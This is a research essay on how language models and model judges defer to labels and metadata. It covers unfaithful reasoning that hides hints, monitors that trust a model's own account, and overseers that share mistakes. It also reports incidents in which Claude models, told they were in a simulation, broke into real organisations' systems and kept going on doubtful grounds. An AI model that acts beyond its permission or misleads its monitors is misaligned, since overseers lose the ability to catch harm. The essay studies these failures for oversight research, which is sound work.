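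The comparison has a weakness, which is that the instructions differed as well as the number of sources. The models had to look for statistical problems in one test and estimate a number in the other. People might also skip a check that nobody asked for. Showing the models only the analyst's message and asking for an estimate would help to separate the two explanations. (Prompts that told the models to check the statistics in the chat also reduced their trust in valid ones.)

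A description of a method is partly content, so it deserves some weight. But it acts like editorial markup when a model relies on the numbers that follow because of how the description sounds. Remarks that revealed a conflict of interest had much less effect. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, these remarks changed the index by about 0.06, compared with about 0.45 for adding a method and valid statistics to a bare number. However, the remarks were indirect, such as "Same model I built when I sourced them", so the models may not have identified them as warnings.

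### Doubts that don't change the answer

In the chat where it settled on 52% to 55%, Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, then gave the analyst's figure "significant weight".

Pradhan and Goley had another model check the written reasoning of five of the models for such doubts. In the customer scenario, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the statistic less than 7% of the time, and when they did, they endorsed the analyst at least 84% of the time. These rates are rough. In a sample of 100 pieces of reasoning, a human reader found doubts in 24 and the checking model in 21, but only 13 pieces were flagged by both.

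Endorsing a source after doubting it isn't always a mistake, since a badly reported interval doesn't prove the underlying estimate is wrong. But the doubt should reduce the source's influence, and an index of 0.82 or more suggests little reduction.

Pradhan and Goley suggest that the habit comes from training text. Technical vocabulary is a fairly good sign of quality in published work, while published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model has little chance to learn that they can be impossible. Results from four stages of OLMo's later training fit this explanation. The difference in index between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61 overall, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06.

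Other experiments have found similar gaps. In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models named the flaw in a causal argument, such as selection bias, in 77% to 91% of cases. In about half of all cases, they named the flaw but gave a final answer that didn't reflect it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports the same behaviour in models that answer from retrieved documents. These models often mentioned a problem with the documents and then answered as if it didn't exist.

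A test with an unreliable source comes closer to deference to markup. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), a source reported which options had produced a reward, and the models could check its reports against a verified record. Some Qwen models correctly concluded that the source always reported the opposite of the truth. When asked which of two new options would produce a reward, they still followed its report more than 80% of the time, although reversing it would have given the right answer. The two questions were in separate prompts, and the second didn't include the models' earlier conclusion. They may have failed to repeat the check, whereas the models in *CausalT5k* failed to apply a conclusion they had just written.

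### Looking for the assessment inside the model

Researchers can also look for an unused assessment in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a prompt. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1, some to distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable jargon and others to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. To check whether a probe generalized, they trained it on one scenario and tested it on another.

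The table shows the average results. Each figure is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 50% is guessing:

| What the probe had to distinguish | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable methods, in the chat | 83% | 92% |
| Valid and impossible statistics, alone | 87% | 88% |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in the chat | 52% | 56% |

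The signal for methods persisted when the researchers removed the effects of message length and jargon. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models represent whether a method sounds appropriate, that this representation carries over between subjects, and that the chat suppresses the models' signal for valid numbers.

Two details make the second conclusion less certain. First, the figures for statistics seen alone count a consistently wrong probe as successful. Probes trained on the disease scenario ranked every pair from the other two scenarios backwards, which counted as 100%. The models therefore probably had no single signal for an impossible number, and the probes may have picked up more superficial features, such as extra decimal places. Second, a probe trained and tested on the customer scenario could still identify the impossible interval in the chat, with a score of 99.5% for OLMo.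 Information about that interval was still present, though the probe may only have been responding to the digits.

The researchers then used causal tracing to find out which parts of the prompt affected Qwen's estimate:

1. They recorded the model's activations and estimate for the original chat.
2. They added random noise to the analyst's description, which changed the estimate.
3. They restored the original activations in one layer at a time, for one part of the prompt, and measured how much of the original estimate returned.

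recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

The measure uses the first digit of the estimate. If the model's average prediction for that digit is 7 originally, 5 with noise and 6.5 after restoration, the recovery is 0.75. In the early layers, restoring the analyst's description recovered much of the estimate. In later layers, the effect moved to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The results were almost identical for valid and impossible statistics. The description mattered a lot when the analyst disagreed with everyone, but hardly at all when two others agreed with the analyst.

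Causal tracing required Qwen to give an estimate immediately, without written reasoning. Models that could answer with or without written reasoning treated valid and impossible statistics similarly in both modes, but this doesn't prove that they reach their answers the same way.

### What probes and interventions can prove

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted information in a prompt almost perfectly but didn't predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a pattern of activations that perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones. Strengthening this pattern barely changed the models' behaviour and made their fabrication worse.

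A probe can also learn something from its training labels that the model never worked out. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the dangers. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But subtracting the figures isn't meaningful, because the first measures how well the probe ranks cases and the second measures the share of dangers caught. The probe was also trained on doctors' verdicts, while the model had to decide for itself what counted as dangerous.

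A failed probe proves even less, because a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. Pradhan and Goley tried a more flexible probe and again found no general signal for valid numbers in the chat, but they acknowledge that one could still exist.

Changing the activations gives better evidence about causes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with model judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. A note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 1.6 points on average, and a note that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered them, by about 0.5. The researchers worked out how negative cues like the first shifted the activations. Adding that shift when the prompt had no cue lowered the score, and subtracting it when the prompt had the cue brought the score close to the original. Random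 changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

This might suggest that the judge's original assessment is still present in the model despite the label. But subtracting the shift could also raise scores that the label had lowered without recovering the judge's view of each answer. Some of the effect seems general, because the shift for one kind of cue was 40% to 50% as effective when the researchers used it in place of another's. Xu and colleagues claim only that the shift is sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether labels normally work through it. Causal tracing has a similar limitation, since other routes through the model may also affect the answer.

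For now, the clearest evidence that a model has an ability it doesn't use comes from its behaviour, such as when it finds the flaw in a number under one prompt but accepts the same number under another.

### Do model judges mention the label?

A model influenced by a label could at least warn readers by mentioning it. In their larger study, Marioriyad and colleagues asked six judges to choose between two answers to a factual question or between two short stories, and to explain each choice. The labels gave the date or source of each text, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. On the factual questions, none of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the date, even though swapping the dates caused the 30-point shift described earlier.

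The table shows the results for stories with two kinds of label. Every shift favoured the text labelled as recent or as the work of an educated author:

| Judge | Shift from date | Explanations mentioning date | Shift from education | Explanations mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
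| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

An honest judge would need to mention the label only when it changed the judge's choice. Rearranging the labels changed GPT-4o's choice in at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, and GPT-4o explained its choice under both arrangements. In each of those 30 pairs, at least one of the two choices must differ from the one it would have made without labels. At least 30 of the 200 explanations, or 15%, should therefore have mentioned the date. For Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories, the minimum is about 35%.

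However, mentioning a label doesn't show that it had an effect. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%, but swapping these labels shifted their choices by only 3 points and 0 points. A judge can also mention a label and still be influenced by it. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 46%, and their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points.

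The prompt may have discouraged disclosure. It called for a brief explanation and listed the verdict before the reason, so the judges probably chose first and then wrote a justification. They are also old models by the standards of late 2026. In a more recent test, *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), filenames that suggested a human or AI author had only a small consistent effect on judges' scores. The filename often had a larger effect on particular texts, but the direction varied, so an average shift would mostly miss these effects.

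Labels may change a judge's explanation even when the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small judge models on pairs of summaries with equivalent content. They falsely labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. When the labels didn't change the verdict, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations still used language that fitted the labels, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges. But Mistral's figure was similar with meaningless labels, so some of that language may be its usual wording.

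### Hints that reasoning leaves out

Researchers noticed the same problem in ordinary question answering before they studied it in model judges. Young (2026) summarises two earlier studies in *Lie to Me*. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their step-by-step reasoning.

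Chen and colleagues followed this with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested models that reason at length before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a related experiment, training rewarded models for using hints, and the models mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

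Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Another model then judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint in cases where the answer had switched to the hinted one:

| Where the hint supposedly came from | Answers that switched | Switches with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 36% |
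| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 54% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grading system | 2,829 | 78% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79% |

The overall rate was 70%, with individual models ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them harder to leave out, and the judge may have applied a looser standard.

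Some of the switches were probably due to chance. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list, with no written hint, produced 186 switches in about as many attempts as were made with the "earlier answer" hint. If a similar number of that hint's 650 switches happened by chance, the models had no reason to mention the hint in more than a quarter of them. The true acknowledgment rate for that hint could be closer to 50% than 36%.

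The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgment. For the professor's opinion, a second method that mainly searched for telltale phrases put the acknowledgment rate at 97% instead of 54%. Many models apparently mentioned the professor without making clear that the opinion had determined their answer.

The final answer shown to the user often omits a hint that the model mentioned in its reasoning. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 88% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

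A more direct test is to insert a thought into the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers added an instruction to avoid an obvious answer, such as Einstein, along with a reason. Some reasons were plausible and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The inserted text changed the models' answers, but the models seldom disclosed its influence.

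*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to an option, and the model might then find reasons that really do lead it to choose that option. The reasoning would describe the later steps accurately and omit only the hint that prompted them. A reader would still need to know about the hint, because without it the model might have looked for reasons to choose a different answer.

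## What deference to markup means for oversight

Developers increasingly use models to check other models' outputs for faults. These overseers may also see flags that people have put on some of the outputs. An overseer that relies on these flags will mainly find faults that people have already found.

Some invented numbers show how a developer could miss this. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. People have flagged 30 of the faulty outputs and none of the sound ones. Overseer A accepts every flag and finds 20% of the 20 faults that people missed. Overseer B also accepts every flag but finds 90% of the missed faults. Neither raises a false alarm. The table adds a program that only copies the flags and an overseer that makes no mistakes:

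| Overseer | Faults caught | Of these, missed by people | Outputs where it agrees with the human flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the flags | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A | 34 | 4 | 996 |
| B | 48 | 18 | 982 |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 20 | 980 |

Scoring the overseers by their agreement with the human flags ranks them in exactly the wrong order, because every fault that people missed counts against the overseer that finds it. B also gets the same score as an overseer that finds no new faults and wrongly flags 18 sound outputs.

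A is right to accept the flags, since they are always correct in this example. It misses faults in the outputs without a flag, either because it takes the missing flag as a sign that the output is sound or because it can't detect the fault. Hiding the flags would help show which. If A then found more of the 20 faults it had missed, it had been deferring to the absence of flags.

The difference between the overseers matters most for outputs that nobody has checked. A catches 68% of the faults when it can see the flags, but on a new batch with no flags it might catch only about 20%, while B would catch about 90%. A's figure without flags could be higher, because people probably miss the harder faults.

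A developer could find out which overseer is better by having people carefully recheck the outputs, at most 18, on which A and B disagree. This would not reveal faults that both overseers missed.

### Overseers that share mistakes

A second overseer helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that raw agreement between models is a poor guide to this, because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. They start from an existing measure that corrects for chance:

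similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Suppose they actually agree on 95% of 1,000 questions. Their similarity is then (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Each model makes 100 mistakes, 75 of them on the same questions. Checking one model's answers against the other's would therefore catch about 25 of its 100 mistakes, compared with about 90 if the mistakes were unrelated.

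Goel and colleagues refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They then had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

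They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, so the trend may have changed. If it has continued, using a different company's model as the overseer gives less protection than it seems to.

### Reporting a fault or predicting a human verdict

An overseer that has learned to predict what people would conclude can reproduce their blind spots without seeing any flags. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering.

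The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. They train an extra part, called the reporter, on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator puts what the system represents about the diamond into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the picture.

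The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people understand the scene. When someone has tampered with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. But if people make any mistakes in labelling the training scenes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces them and so matches the labels better.

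Similarly, if a developer trained an overseer on the human flags for the 1,000 outputs, then wherever people had missed a fault, training would favour an overseer that predicts the flags over one that reports the fault.

A label-swap test would not detect a human simulator. Removing or swapping the flags affects an overseer that relies on them, but a human simulator works from the content and would still report the same 30 faults. An overseer that passes the test can work without the flags, but it may still miss the faults that people miss.

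Researchers have had trouble finding a training method that reliably favours the direct translator. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers change more when the system's internal state changes. But a reporter could satisfy this by using the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among stories that a person would find consistent with the picture. Its answers would vary a lot but still not reveal the tampering. More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn what an ideal evaluator would conclude.

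### Copying a weak supervisor's errors

In an early experiment on this problem, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers finetuned large models on labels produced by smaller ones. The small model, or supervisor, stood in for people who supervise a model more capable than themselves. The researchers measured how far the large model, or student, rose above its supervisor:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

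For example, suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time. If the large model reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels and would reach 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is close to what a model judge does, they usually recovered only about 10%.

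The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it kept learning from the faulty labels.

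Other results were more encouraging. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers also added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, partly because the student copied fewer mistakes. It helped less, or did slight harm, when the two models were close in size.

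The researchers suggest that a small model's mistakes may be hard for another model to imitate. Human mistakes may be easier to imitate if they follow a simple pattern, as when the labellers in the earlier example overlooked politely worded cruelty. A flag in the prompt is easier still, since the student only has to copy it. An overseer that learns from outputs with visible flags might therefore defer more than these students did.

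A student model can surpass its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that the student improves more when it disagrees more. Goel and colleagues similarly found, across 12 pairs of models, that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Choosing an overseer for its agreement with human flags therefore selects against the disagreement that makes a capable overseer useful.

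### The same code with a different description

Code review is a form of oversight in which the reviewer often sees names and verdicts alongside the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues tested eight models on finding security flaws. They kept the code the same and changed what the prompt said about the code's author, how it worded the task, or which verdict it attributed to an earlier automated check. Their main set contained 435 flawed pieces of code and 435 sound counterparts.

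All three kinds of change affected verdicts, and the wording of the task had the most consistent effect. Most models shifted towards the earlier verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the flawed code when the earlier verdict was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe", but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the sound code. GPT 5.2 shifted the other way, with detections down 9 points and false alarms down 11.

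Across all the models and changes, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. The added words changed how often the models reported a flaw but hardly improved their ability to tell flawed code from sound code.

Shahriar and colleagues see this as evidence of bias, because a model that was merely prompted to look more closely would not find more flaws in sound code. That argument is weaker for the earlier verdicts. Since the verdicts in the experiment were unrelated to the truth, a model that correctly combined a believable verdict with its own uncertain check would also flag more of both sound and flawed code. The models' own checks were poor, since only about half of the code they flagged was flawed, which is no better than guessing on this set. A label from a reliable scanner would therefore deserve a lot of weight. Similarly, some of the task wordings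 stressed the consequences of missing a flaw, which can be a good reason to flag doubtful code.

Even a reasonable shift in verdicts can mislead a reader if the explanation is wrong. GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine flawed pieces of code from "safe" to "vulnerable" when the prompt attributed the code to a security expert. It identified the real flaw in only two, and in five it described clearly the wrong flaw.

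The author's name and the earlier verdict changed detection more for flaws that require following a program's logic than for flaws with an easily recognised pattern. The earlier verdict changed detection by an average of about 17 points for logic flaws and 10 for pattern flaws. Both therefore had the most influence on detecting the flaws that are hardest to see, which are also the ones people are most likely to need help with.

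Some review tools also show the model a title and description written by the person who submitted the code, so some of the markup comes from the person whose work the overseer is checking.

### Models that treated real systems as simulated

A label can also apply to everything a model sees during a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Their task was to break into fictional targets, so being told it was a simulation gave them a reason to treat any realistic system they found as part of the exercise.

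Anthropic initially concluded that the models had believed the claim and the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew the strong claims about what the models had believed. Anthropic now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

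Part of the new evidence came from testing whether the models could recognise signs that a system was real. Researchers took the outputs that a model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh instances of the same model, without the rest of the run. They compared the answers with the original model's written reasoning:

| Model | Outputs that fresh instances read as real | Outputs that the original reasoning treated as real |
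|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

The comparison for Mythos 5 is uneven because the researchers asked the fresh instances whether each output was real but didn't ask the original model. That could explain why the original model's reasoning didn't address this for 27% of its actions, but not why it described the outputs as part of the simulation for another 72%. The comparison for the research model is fairer because it covers a period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet it had reached was real.

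Some discounting of realistic details was reasonable, because designers of security tests often include them. A model that knows it is in a test should give them less weight than a model that sees them with no context. The fresh instances lacked both the claim about the simulation and the history of the run. Giving other fresh instances the claim but not the history would show how much of the gap came from the claim.

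Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed its run with an added record suggesting that the company was genuine, it still acted against the target about two-thirds of the time. When they instead added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A more forceful note from the user stopped the actions completely. The model's behaviour depended more on whether it seemed to have permission than on whether the target was real.

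### Did the models believe the label or use it as an excuse?

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed the systems were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it more cautious. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan. With added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. It continued to act outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs.

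This counts against the first reading but doesn't refute it. A model could write that the systems "might be real" while putting the probability at, say, 5%. Acting as if they were simulated would still be reckless if the possible harm was serious.

The model's answers to questions are harder to explain as honest belief. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, although the question contained no new evidence. When the model admitted that real harm was possible and was challenged in this way, it retreated to certainty that it was in a simulation 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% against 13%).

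However, when researchers inserted a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. If the label had been only an excuse, the model could have dismissed this statement as part of the simulation too.

One sentence about the environment helped start the behaviour and another stopped it, while evidence in the systems themselves made little difference. Both effects look like deference to markup. The internal research model showed a similar pattern. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again only 5.5% of the time. It did so every time when they began its reasoning with an assertion that the target was real, and never when the assertion was that the target was simulated.

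A third influence was what the model had already done in the run. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop immediately 90% of the time when it came last in the prompt, but only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since reading it. The model may have continued partly because it had already started.

The best explanation is probably that the label at first made it plausible that everything was simulated, and the model's pursuit of the task then kept it from revising that view. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. It did find some signs of unspoken doubt using tools that interpret the model's internal activations, but it calls these results inconclusive. It does not report rerunning the whole task without the original claim about the simulation, which would be the most direct test of how much the label mattered.

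Accurate instructions would prevent most of the harm if the models simply believed the label, but if they were looking for a reason to continue, they might find another one. The research model's behavior gives some support to the second possibility. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it left those systems alone in every replay, but then always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

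Training may have encouraged this conclusion. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so "this isn't real" is usually correct during training, and models could learn to assume it without checking. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. Anthropic found no single root cause, and it relied heavily on other models to classify the results when it assessed its own. It has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents.

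In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about a separate incident, over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

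### When the monitor reads the model's own account

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews a model's actions and written reasoning afterwards. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. Mythos 5 had described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, and the monitor treated this as true.

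Overseer A's problem is more serious here, because the model under supervision wrote the markup. A monitor that accepts a model's account of its actions will mainly find the harm that the model has recognised, even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. The monitor flagged nothing when given only that model's actions. The actions alone may not have been enough to show that the target was real.

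Other monitors did better. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous security work would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth, and so would new monitors built to detect models leaving their test environments. A classifier from its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. Here too, the monitor's decision may have depended on how it categorized the run.

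## What reduces deference to markup

A countermeasure is worth having only if the harm it prevents from wrong labels outweighs the benefit it loses from correct ones. Many experiments can't show whether it does because they use only wrong labels, so a model that ignores every label looks perfect.

### Telling the judge to disregard the label

The easiest countermeasure is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two such instructions when GPT-4.1 was scoring a summary and its prompt included a random failing score from an earlier attempt. One asked the model to analyze each scoring criterion step by step. The other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revision.

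| Added instruction | Score without the metadata | Score with the metadata | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop, and step-by-step reasoning made it larger while using 18% more tokens. The warning raised the score with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark of 4, but it also raised the score when there was no metadata.

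The warning worked better on the 441 business messages that GPT-4.1 had to classify. Adding up the study's two groups of messages gives the number it classified correctly:

| Added instruction | Correct with no label | Correct with a wrong label | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Reason step by step | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Disregard the metadata | 229 | 213 | 16 |

The scoring test used only one summary, so it is unclear whether warnings generally work better for classification. Because every label was wrong, the results also don't show how much the warning hurts performance when a label is right.

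### General suspicion and discrimination

Pradhan and Goley tested instructions on both good and bad evidence. In their workplace chats, an analyst who disagreed with three other sources gave either valid or impossible statistics. A prompt can make a model trust the analyst less in both cases (general suspicion) or mainly when the statistics are impossible (discrimination).

They tried a generic prompt to evaluate all sources critically, a statistical prompt to verify that the reported numbers were consistent, and a checklist that named the exact checks, such as the width of confidence intervals. The table shows the analyst's influence on two models, using the same index as before:

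| Prompt | Opus 4.5, impossible | Opus 4.5, valid | Sonnet 4.5, impossible | Sonnet 4.5, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Generic | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Statistical | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Checklist | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The statistical prompt reduced the influence of valid statistics on Sonnet 4.5 by 0.17 and of impossible ones by 0.15, so Sonnet became more skeptical of both but no better at telling them apart. For Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.05 and 0.24, so the prompt mostly helped it distinguish the two. The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in both models, but it reduced the influence of valid ones more than the statistical prompt did.

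Pradhan and Goley call the overall result blanket skepticism, which seems too strong for Opus. Some of the lost trust in valid statistics may also have been an improvement, since weighting all four sources equally would give an index of only 0.25. But the checklist is unrealistic, as Pradhan and Goley point out, because its writer has to know in advance what is wrong. It also slightly increased the influence of impossible statistics on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1.

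### Naming the bias

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for prompting. Model judges chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one to which invented citations had been added. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90.6% when the prompt warned it about authority bias. Gemma 4 26B improved from 51.0% to 74.8%.

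Asking the judge to critique its first verdict and then reconsider helped less than the warning, raising Opus 4.6 to 84.4%. The judge's critique typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described the verdict as unbiased. Critiquing corrected 28 of the judge's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62.

The invented citation was always on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%, so the test can't show whether a judge recognized invented citations or distrusted all citations. Putting genuine citations on some of the correct answers would fix this.

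A debiasing prompt reduced accuracy in a study that included correct cues as well as incorrect ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, told Qwen3-4B which of two answers most people supposedly preferred. The model answered correctly 84% of the time when the supposed majority was right and 70% of the time when the majority was wrong. Instructions to resist social influence lowered these figures to 73% and 65%.

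### Hiding the label

In blind evaluation, the judge never sees the label, so the label can't affect the verdict. *SGHA* (2026), which compares methods of finding research problems, hides the name of the method from five model judges and matches scores to methods only after the judges have finished.

Developers first have to find all the markup. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an audit that found that a judge's prompt included the average human score for each item. These averages pulled the judge's scores upward and made the planned comparison with human scores partly circular. The paper therefore reports results for the same 324 cases with and without the averages.

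Removing names may not hide an author. According to *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), even a small amount of scientific text contains signs of authorship that models can use but human reviewers can't reliably detect. Hedges are even harder to hide, because removing one can change the claim.

The harm from blinding depends on how good the judge is. In the invented example at the start, the tags should never have reversed the model's verdict at even stakes, so hiding them would do no harm. With the weaker check from the same example, the model would get 600 of the 2,000 claims wrong on its own, compared with 400 if it followed the tags. Hiding a retraction notice could be especially harmful, because the models Thelwall tested were so poor at finding real errors in papers.

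### Judging first and reading the label afterwards

A developer can keep the label's information and still obtain an independent assessment by working in two stages:

1. Ask the model for a verdict and a probability without showing the label.
2. Save the answer so that nothing later can change it.
3. Combine it with the label.

A program can use Bayes' rule to combine the model's own estimate with the tag, so the model never needs to see the tag. For example, if the model gives a claim a 20% chance of being false, a "disputed" tag that is four times as common on false claims as on true ones would raise that to 50%. This works only if the model's probabilities are roughly accurate, somebody has measured the tag's reliability, and the model and the tag don't tend to be wrong about the same claims.

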